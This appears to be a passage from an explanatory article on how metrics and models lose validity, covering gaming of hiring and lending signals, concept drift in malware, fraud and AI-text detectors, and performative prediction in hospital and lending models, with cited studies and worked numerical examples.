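Callbacks reflect what employers believed, so the 52% fall shows that employers relied less on tailoring, but not that tailoring had become less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this more directly. It studies coding jobs on the same site, using a language model to judge how well each letter fitted its job. Before AI writing tools spread, workers with better-tailored letters tended to have spent more time on their applications, and this effort predicted whether they would complete the job. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and among letters from the site's own tool, more tailoring went with less effort.

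Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the earlier data and used it to simulate a market without informative letters. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price alone. The simulation assumes a total loss of the signal and does not measure changes in who got hired after April 2023. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in their data.

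Galdin and Silbert also estimate that everything else employers could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. If that is right, employers who replaced letters with reputation scores chose a measure that is harder to game but only weakly related to ability.

### Lenders who stopped looking beyond the form

In the American mortgage market, lenders adapted to the model used to score borrowers. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. Investors saw a few reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender could learn more by talking to the applicant, for instance that a job was insecure, but had little reason to find out or act on the answer if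 it planned to sell the loan.

A hypothetical example shows how this makes a default model inaccurate. Of 100 applicants with identical credit scores and loan terms, 50 have secure jobs and a 6% chance of default, and 50 have insecure jobs and a 20% chance. A lender that keeps its loans approves only the secure applicants, so a model fitted to those loans predicts a 6% default rate for anyone with that score and those terms. A lender that sells its loans approves all 100, and their expected default rate is 13%. The model can be wrong in this way even if every reported fact is accurate and no borrower has changed.

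Rajan, Seru and Vig found this pattern in the data. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates on the reported facts alone, and the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. A default model fitted to the period of low securitisation then underpredicted later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom unreported information, such as what a lender could learn by talking to them, mattered most. Falling house prices also caused defaults in those years. A general downturn could explain why the model's forecasts were too low, but it explains less well why they were worst for these borrowers.

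### Words that became notorious

Some people adapt just to avoid looking suspicious. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, certain words became much more common in scientific writing, most famously "delve". In *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications Through Excess Vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues compared word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with those predicted from earlier trends. From the excess, they estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

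The best-known markers of AI-written text soon became less useful. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several similar words became much less common in arXiv abstracts soon after researchers drew attention to them in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", continued to become more common, so authors probably had not just stopped using AI. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors were choosing or editing the output more carefully, although changes to the models could have had the same effect.

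Suppose that "delve" appears in 0.1% of abstracts that people write alone and 4% of those they write with AI. If authors use AI for 20% of abstracts, the word appears in 0.88% of all abstracts, and an analyst can work backwards to the 20%. A year later the true share is 30%, but authors now delete the word so often that it appears in only 1% of AI-assisted abstracts. It therefore appears in 0.37% of all abstracts, and the analyst's old formula gives an AI share of 7%, down from 20%, even though AI use has risen.

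Marker words can also produce false positives. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words associated with ChatGPT became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. If people pick up the vocabulary themselves, a marker word becomes weaker evidence that any individual writer used ChatGPT. Deleting marker words affects Kobak and colleagues' method less than it affects a count of "delve", because their method can use hundreds of words, including many that nobody has thought to remove.

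### When adapting is real improvement

Some adaptation is real improvement rather than gaming. A student who studies because there is an exam learns something, and a borrower who pays bills on time to improve a credit score becomes a more reliable payer. A rule's designer may want this response. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their model leaves such cases out. Their experiment was very unlikely to include them, because making extra phone calls for a week does not turn someone into a high earner.

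Adaptation can also reveal quality without improving it. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, if abler people can send a signal more easily, their willingness to send it indicates ability. In the lending example with w = 1, the correlation between observed phone use and quality is 0.55 when applicants' ease of gaming the measure is unrelated to their quality. If the applicants who can change their phone use easily are also better borrowers, by one standard deviation on average, the correlation is 0.80. When the original behaviour is a poor guide to quality, people's response to the rule can make it a better one, as happens in a simulation in the 2020 paper.

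This also explains why making effort more equal did harm on Freelancer.com but not in the lending example. Phone use was informative because people naturally differed in it, and those differences remained when everyone shifted by the same amount. Tailored letters were informative largely because good applicants could write them with less effort. The AI tool made them easy for nearly everyone to write, so the letters lost most of their information.

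A rising score looks the same in all these cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring the true outcome. The most direct method is to disclose the rule, or offer the reward, to a randomly chosen half of the users and then compare the two halves.

| Effect of disclosure | Average true outcome | How well the score ranks people |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming at unequal cost | No better | Worse |
| Real improvement | Better | Could go either way |
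| Revealed quality | No better | Better |

The middle row shows why the two comparisons should be kept separate. If an exam leads every weak student to study until they match the strong ones, the scores will no longer distinguish between students, and someone looking only at the correlation would conclude that the exam had failed. Mixed cases are also common, such as when students learn both mathematics and the examiner's habits.

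Without an experiment, a developer can ask whether changing the behaviour would plausibly change the outcome. A model trained only to predict does not answer this causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that designing a rule to encourage real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. Restricting a model to causes excludes many useful predictors. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the best single predictors of income or intelligence, and it was also easy to manipulate. A lender that looked instead at whether applicants had repaid earlier small loans would encourage a habit it wants, although some people would repay several small loans only to qualify for a large one and then default on it.

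## How attackers make detection metrics misleading

Fraudsters, spammers and malware authors search for cases that a detector gets wrong and repeat whatever works. Their successes are hard to track because the detector has already classed them as legitimate. A bank learns of a missed fraud only if the cardholder notices it, and a mail provider learns of missed spam only if the recipient reports it instead of deleting it. Borrowers who game a credit score are easier to track, because the lender knows who got a loan and eventually learns who repaid it.

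Because attackers try to avoid detection, a detector's precision is much easier to measure than its recall. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which can be measured by checking the alerts. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, so measuring it requires knowing about the attacks it missed.

### A test score stuck at 95%

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the attacks that were common when its developers built it, and 40% of a new kind. At launch, the new kind makes up 10% of attacks, so recall is

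0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

Attackers notice what gets through and do more of it. Once the new kind makes up 60% of attacks, recall is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 40% = 62%

The detector hasn't changed, so it still scores 95% on a frozen test set of old attacks.

Adding recent attacks to the test set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company can add only attacks it knows about. If it knows about them only because the detector caught them, the detector will score 100% on them. Now suppose the company knows the catch rate for each kind of attack, and uses recent catches only to estimate how common each kind is. Of every 100 attacks, the detector catches 38 of the 40 old ones and 24 of the 60 new ones. The new kind therefore makes up 60% of attacks but only 39% of catches, so the company underestimates how common it is, and its estimate of recall is still too high.

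| | New kind is 10% of attacks | New kind is 60% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Real recall | 89.5% | 62% |
| Score on the frozen test set | 95% | 95% |
| New kind's share of caught attacks | 4.5% | 39% |
| Recall estimated from the mix of caught attacks | 92.5% | 74% |

The daily alerts may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the detector faces 1,000 attacks a month at launch, catches 895 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. If attacks grow to 1,444 a month as the mix changes, the detector still catches 895. With the same 100 false alarms, its precision and number of alerts stay the same, but missed attacks rise from 105 to 549 a month. To find them, the company would have to check cases the detector passed, for instance through random audits.

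### Testing malware detectors in date order

Researchers can overestimate recall before a detector is in use by testing it on attacks that closely resemble its training data. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues studied this problem in Android malware detection in *TESSERACT* (2018). Published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Many of these scores came from random splits, in which researchers shuffle apps from several years, train on most of them and test on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split will probably put some members of every family in the training data. A deployed detector also faces families that didn't exist when it was trained.

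TESSERACT requires a test to follow three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Malware and legitimate apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can score well by telling old apps from new ones.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

A test set with an unrealistically high share of malware can hide a detector's almost complete failure. A detector called MaMaDroid, trained on 2014 apps of which 90% were malware, had an F1 of 0.30 on later apps with 10% malware and 0.96 on later apps with 90% malware. The 0.96 is barely better than the 0.95 it would have scored by flagging every app as malware.

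The main experiment used 129,728 apps, with 2014 for training and each month of 2015 and 2016 for testing. To summarise N monthly scores f(1) to f(N), the researchers introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. It averages each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an AUT of (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A steady 0.6 would give the same AUT, so the monthly scores are still worth plotting.

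| | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with random splits | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| F1 in date order (AUT, 24 months) | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Precision in date order (AUT) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Recall in date order (AUT) | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| False alarms | 965 | 274 |
| Missed malware | 3,851 | 5,689 |

A security team that saw only the alerts would have thought MaMaDroid was slightly better than the other detector, even though it caught less than half as much malware.

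MaMaDroid also had the highest published score, but a deep-learning detector did best in the date-ordered test, with an AUT of 0.64. The ranking changed in an extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and a reduced set of features. In date order, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.47 and the deep-learning detector 0.36, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 under random splits. Both studies trained on 2014 apps, so the best detector can evidently depend on which apps and features the researchers use and how long a period the test covers. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) recommends repeating the test over rolling windows to avoid "lucky" splits, and warns that the 10% malware share may be out of date.

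### The same decay in newer malware data

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year for testing. These are the results for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Legitimate apps flagged |
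|---|---|---|---|
| The held-back months | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer, but the detector went from missing almost no malware to missing nearly two-thirds of it. Its performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. About 37% of the apps were malware, so by TESSERACT's standards the F1 scores are probably too high.

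The decay also had causes other than attackers. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dataset built at the same university and reports that the features of legitimate apps had changed more than those of malware, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Regular labelling greatly slowed the decay but did not stop it. The F1 of a detector that received correct labels for 400 new apps every month fell from 95.9% in 2014 to 70.5% in 2018–2025, while detectors that used the same kind of features without updates scored only 28% to 36% in the later period.

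Decay can be much milder over shorter periods. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a Windows malware detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection. Its AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986 in the later months, but the AUC alone did not reveal two problems. Malware from families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the detector caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% for known families. In one month, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62%.

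Some designs may also stay accurate longer than others. In *Moirae* (2026), one conventional Android detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021, while a system of language-model agents stayed at about 87–92%. However, the language model had probably been trained on text written after 2021, which would have given it the kind of future information that TESSERACT's rules exclude.

All these studies also depend on the malware eventually being recognised, because their labels come mainly from antivirus products. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. They were identified only because enough products flagged them in a new scan at least 30 days later. If every product still misses a malicious file at that point, the file is labelled benign, and when a better detector flags it, the result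 counts as a false alarm.

### Fraud labels come mostly from alerts

Card-fraud teams see even less of the fraud they miss. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a detection process modelled on an industrial partner's system and reports experiments on more than 75 million transactions. A classifier ranks each day's authorised transactions by risk. Investigators then phone the cardholders behind the riskiest few, and those calls provide the only quick labels.

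Cardholders report other frauds by disputing charges. After a set period, perhaps a month, the system treats every undisputed transaction as genuine and adds it to the training data. So if neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed a fraud, the next classifier is trained on it as a genuine purchase.

Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier by the number of frauds it finds divided by the number of alerts investigators can check. This suits investigators, who may start ignoring alerts if too many are false. But if they can check 100 alerts a day and 60 are frauds, the score is 60% whether there were 200 frauds that day or 400, even though the alerts caught 30% of the frauds in the first case and 15% in the second.

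The delay also makes it harder to keep the classifier current. The investigators' recent labels are few and cover only cards that already looked suspicious, while the delayed labels cover nearly everything but may describe last month's fraud. In an earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo found that training a separate classifier on each set of labels and combining their outputs substantially improved the precision of alerts. When two classifiers raise the same number of alerts on the same transactions, higher precision means more frauds caught. We can't conclude this when comparing different months, because the amount of fraud may have changed.

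### AI-text detectors and new language models

AI-text detectors can decay even when nobody is trying to fool them, because new language models use words differently. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then trained their own detectors, setting each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

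A detector trained on text from one model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. In practice, text from a new model usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 later versions. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

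Those two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works, because it may do well for a year and then fail with a single release.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, a commercial detector. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had screened one of its 2026 tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review. In their test, Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a false-positive rate of 0.02%. It missed 6.5% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer ones, where a miss means it labelled the text fully human.

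Tolerating misses to avoid false accusations is reasonable, since a false accusation can keep an honest author from being published. But it makes the number of flags a bad measure of AI use. If authors who had been using GPT-5 all switched to Muse-Glimmer, the share of their abstracts that Pangram flagged would fall from 93.5% to 20.2%, and an editor might conclude that most of them had stopped using AI.

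### How far updates help

Detector makers update their products. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it, so the 79.8% figure may not apply to later versions.

Independent tests support this reply on false positives, but the evidence on misses is mixed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, or about 0.01%. It also reports that Pangram 4 missed 29% of non-English AI text, though it caught about twice as much as an open detector. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. That is a good result, but a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 texts. Neither test covers the Muse-Glimmer rewrites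 that defeated the older version.

Retraining also involves a compromise. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a journal that had training examples from all 23 versions:

- Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts because the false alarms added up.
- Training one detector on a mixture of all 23 versions kept false alarms at 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer rewrites.
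- Making the 23 detectors stricter, so that together they raised about as few false alarms as the single one, still left one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites undetected.

Dropping old model versions from the training data wouldn't be safe either, because detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. These detectors were small, and the trade-off may be less severe for a company with a larger model and more data.

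General-purpose language models may offer an alternative to trained detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the best ones now match trained detectors, with almost no false positives on documents the researchers could trust were written by humans. The apparent false positive rate is higher on newer text, but nobody could verify who wrote those documents, so some may be AI-written.

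### Edited text, and truth that nobody can check

Detector updates help less when people and AI have both worked on a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that high Pangram scores on AI-written academic text largely disappeared after further rewriting. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that conferences can't yet enforce a rule that lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them.

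Detectors often have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly AI-written, but treating that label as evidence of AI use makes false accusations more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero had a very low false-positive rate when only its "AI" labels counted. The rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted.

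The same researchers could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which applicants had used AI. A bank can usually get a true answer by phoning the cardholder, but applicants who used AI have good reason to deny it, and a careful reader may not be able to tell. Comparing detectors is only a partial check. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. At least one detector was wrong about each of those 108 articles, but the comparison can't show which.

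## When a model's predictions change the outcome

When people act on a prediction, they can make it wrong or help it come true, even if nobody is gaming the model. For example, a hospital model predicts that a patient is likely to have a heart attack, so doctors prescribe a drug and the heart attack never happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they are supposed to forecast. The model's owners then judge it on data that its own predictions helped to produce.

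### A model that looks wrong because it helped

Suppose a hospital model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a serious complication without treatment. The hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. Treatment halves the risk, so 150 patients have the complication instead of 300. To an analyst who compares the predictions with the outcomes, the model will appear to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

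The model is still right about what happens to patients without treatment, which is what the hospital needs to know when it decides whom to treat. But comparing predicted and observed complications stopped being a good test of the model once people acted on the predictions, so the metric decayed even though the model did not.

Now suppose the hospital sees 1,000 similar patients every year and retrains the model on the previous year's records. The retrained model predicts a 15% risk, so the patients no longer qualify for treatment.

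| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Complications | How the prediction looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 150 | Twice too high |
| 2 | 15% | No | 300 | Half what it should be |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 150 | Twice too high |

Each model fits the latest records perfectly and is wrong by a factor of two once the hospital uses it. A job centre in Bavaria could have a similar problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the centre assigns training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, those people will look lower-risk in the next set of records.

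Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the better a medical model like this and its treatments are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting may not be the best response, and recommend modelling the treatment together with the outcome. The hospital's model would then give two numbers for each patient, 30% without treatment and 15% with it, and the hospital would keep treating because of the difference.

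Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, say that models that predict a patient's risk without treatment ideally need data from randomised trials. A developer who uses ordinary records has to assume that they contain everything that affected both who got treated and how patients fared. Once the hospital treats every high-risk patient, it has no new untreated cases to check the predictions against, unless it withholds treatment from some of them.

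Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. To compare models, they fixed sensitivity (another name for recall) at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. They tried three arrangements:

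- A model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A death model built after the hospital had started using a kidney-injury model lost 8% to 15%.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Developers could easily miss the loss in the second arrangement, because their new model has never influenced anyone's care. To notice it, they would have to know that a different model had already changed their training data. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method works in every case, and that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. The ranges are wide because they reflect different assumptions about adherence and treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation therefore shows that the damage can be large, but not how large it usually is.

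### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that will appear once a model with parameters θ is deployed. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. If the distribution depends on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. L(θ, D) is the average loss, or error, of model θ on data from D.

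A stable model S is the best model for the data it produces:

L(S, D(S)) ≤ L(θ, D(S)) for every θ

An optimal model O has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that candidate would produce:

L(O, D(O)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

An example adapted from one of theirs shows how the two can differ. A video site predicts whether visitors will watch a clip. Left alone, 70% would watch a clip of type A and 30% a clip of type B. The site gives more prominence to clips with high predictions, so each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the share who watch:

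share who watch A = 70 + 0.2 × (prediction − 50)

Type B is the mirror image, with low predictions making people less likely to watch.

| Model | Prediction for A | Share who watch A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before launch | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true exactly. The optimal model exaggerates by more than six points but still has the lowest error. Its exaggeration leads slightly more people to watch A and slightly fewer to watch B, and more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this steering and distinguishes it from learning, which means fitting the existing data better. Either can lower the error score, so a falling score doesn't prove that the site understands its visitors better.

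To check whether a model is stable, its owner can collect data while it is in use, retrain, and see whether the new model does any better. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even when a different model would have a lower loss. Optimality is much harder to check because those data don't generally show how an untried model would perform.

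### When retraining settles down

If the video site keeps retraining, its prediction for A goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon settles at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ / β

The three terms are:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.
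- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. Picture the loss as a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom. γ is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere, and a more sharply curved bowl holds the parameters more firmly in place.
- β, the smoothness of the loss. This limits how much the slope of the bowl can change when a data point or a parameter changes by one unit.

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. So each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most βε/γ. If that ratio is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original value. If it is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases like this in which retraining never settles, much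 like the lender's weight, which kept alternating between 0.95 and 0.05.

"Performative Prediction" also shows that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex, the data respond only weakly to the model, and the loss does not change too quickly with the data. A company whose predictions have little influence on the data can therefore retrain as usual and end up with a nearly optimal model.

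### Thresholds and other gaps in the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to the hospital, because lowering the prediction from 20.1% to 19.9% stops treatment for all 1,000 patients and doubles their complication rate, and no finite ε can bound how much the data change with the prediction. The hospital has no stable model, since predictions of 20% or more lead to a 15% complication rate and lower predictions lead to 30%.

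As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so continuity means that some forecast in that range must be exactly right. The hospital's complication rate doesn't change continuously. It jumps from 30% to 15%, skipping the point where the forecast and the outcome would have been equal.

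*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a mixture of models can be stable on average, however abruptly outcomes respond to predictions. The mixture is a random choice among the models produced by a "no regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For some losses, including squared error, retraining on all past data is a no-regret method.

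Suppose the hospital does this, starting with 1,000 untreated patients from before the launch. Its predictions are 30%, 22.5%, 20%, 18.75%, 21%, 20% and 19.3%, and they settle near 20%. From the second year on, it treats patients in two years out of every three. The long-run complication rate is 20%, the average of 15%, 15% and 30%, so the predictions look almost perfect. But about 200 patients a year have complications, compared with 150 if the hospital had always treated them. Stability guarantees that the predictions fit in hindsight, but it doesn't guarantee that the hospital makes the treatment decisions that lead to the fewest complications.

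The original theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead defines the distribution map in terms of the model's predictions. The basic map assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, which excludes habits that build up over years and changes that the model didn't cause. Finally, the theory assumes that the model's owner sees the outcome of every case, but a lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes.

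### Harmful models that rank patients better

The hospital's predictions were self-defeating because it treated the patients with the worst prospects. Predictions can be self-fulfilling when doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good prospects. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. Without ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Even if ECMO has improved since, the records can't show the benefit because none of these patients receive it.

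van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a common accuracy measure can improve while this happens. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a medical centre that used to treat everyone decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours worse odds, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped.

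Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-tumour patients and 50 of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. Without it, 70 of the slow-tumour patients still survive, but only 30 of the fast-tumour patients do. The table compares this example with the earlier hospital, to which we add 1,000 low-risk patients whose complication rate is always 10%. AUC again measures how often the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it.

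| | AUC before use | AUC after use | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats high-risk patients | 0.66 | 0.56 | 150 fewer complications |
| Centre withdraws radiotherapy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths within six months |

Anyone monitoring AUC would withdraw the helpful model and keep the harmful one. The helpful model made patients harder to rank because it narrowed the gap between the two groups' outcomes, whereas the harmful model widened that gap.

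A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would reveal a change in both cases. The cancer model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

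These proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. In simulations of that setting, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The study included no real patients, so it establishes that such models can exist but not how common they are.

### Borrowers who never get the chance to repay

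A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when the decision that follows a prediction determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Courts have the same problem, because a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with a predicted default rate of 10% or less. The model correctly predicts a 5% rate for 500 applicants. It also predicts 5% for another 250 whose true rate is 20%, and 25% for a further 250 whose true rate is 8%. In the first year, the lender makes 750 loans and 75 borrowers default, twice as many as predicted. The lender then retrains the model, identifies the risky group and stops lending to it. In the second year, it makes 500 loans and expects 25 defaults, which is how many occur.

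The model now looks perfect, but the lender is still refusing 250 people who would have met its standard. Bad loans produce defaults that the next model learns from, but wrongful refusals produce no repayment data, so retraining can leave them in place indefinitely. The model's measured accuracy may even improve as it gets stricter, because the lender no longer sees outcomes for the cases that are hardest to predict.

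Approving a few refused applicants won't necessarily show a lender how the whole group would have repaid. If loan officers interview some of them and approve the most convincing, those borrowers will probably repay more often than the others would have. The lender would get a fairer estimate by approving a small share of refused applicants at random, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

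### How large the effects are in live systems

A prediction can change an outcome only if somebody acts on it and the action works. For the hospital, let r be the untreated risk, a the share of flagged patients whose treatment changes because of the model, and e the fraction of complications that treatment prevents. The observed rate is then

r × (1 − a × e)

With r = 30%, a = 1 and e = 0.5, this gives the 15% in the example. If staff act on only 30% of warnings and treatment prevents 20% of complications, the observed rate is 28.2%. In a group of 1,000 patients, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

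In many real systems, a model's predictions may have only a weak effect on outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which caseworkers received recommendations on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, and largely ignored them. It also cites an outside evaluation of a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Staff who receive that many poor warnings may stop paying attention to them.

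Wisconsin's schools provide shaky evidence for large performative effects. Farina and Perdomo cite the state as a real case in which students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for extra help. But Liu and colleagues, who include Perdomo, say that an observational study of the state's dropout warning system suggested weak or null effects. The software's cutoff may not produce a jump in outcomes if schools do little differently for the students below it.

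Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. A dropout model trained before the programme would probably have overstated the risk for students who received the advice. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the predictions.

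Without a trial, a model's influence is difficult to separate from other changes. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments, but they warn that such tools often arrive alongside wider reforms. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes that developers run randomised tests during data collection, before they deploy a model, to detect whether predictions affect outcomes. It notes that there has been little work on testing this early.

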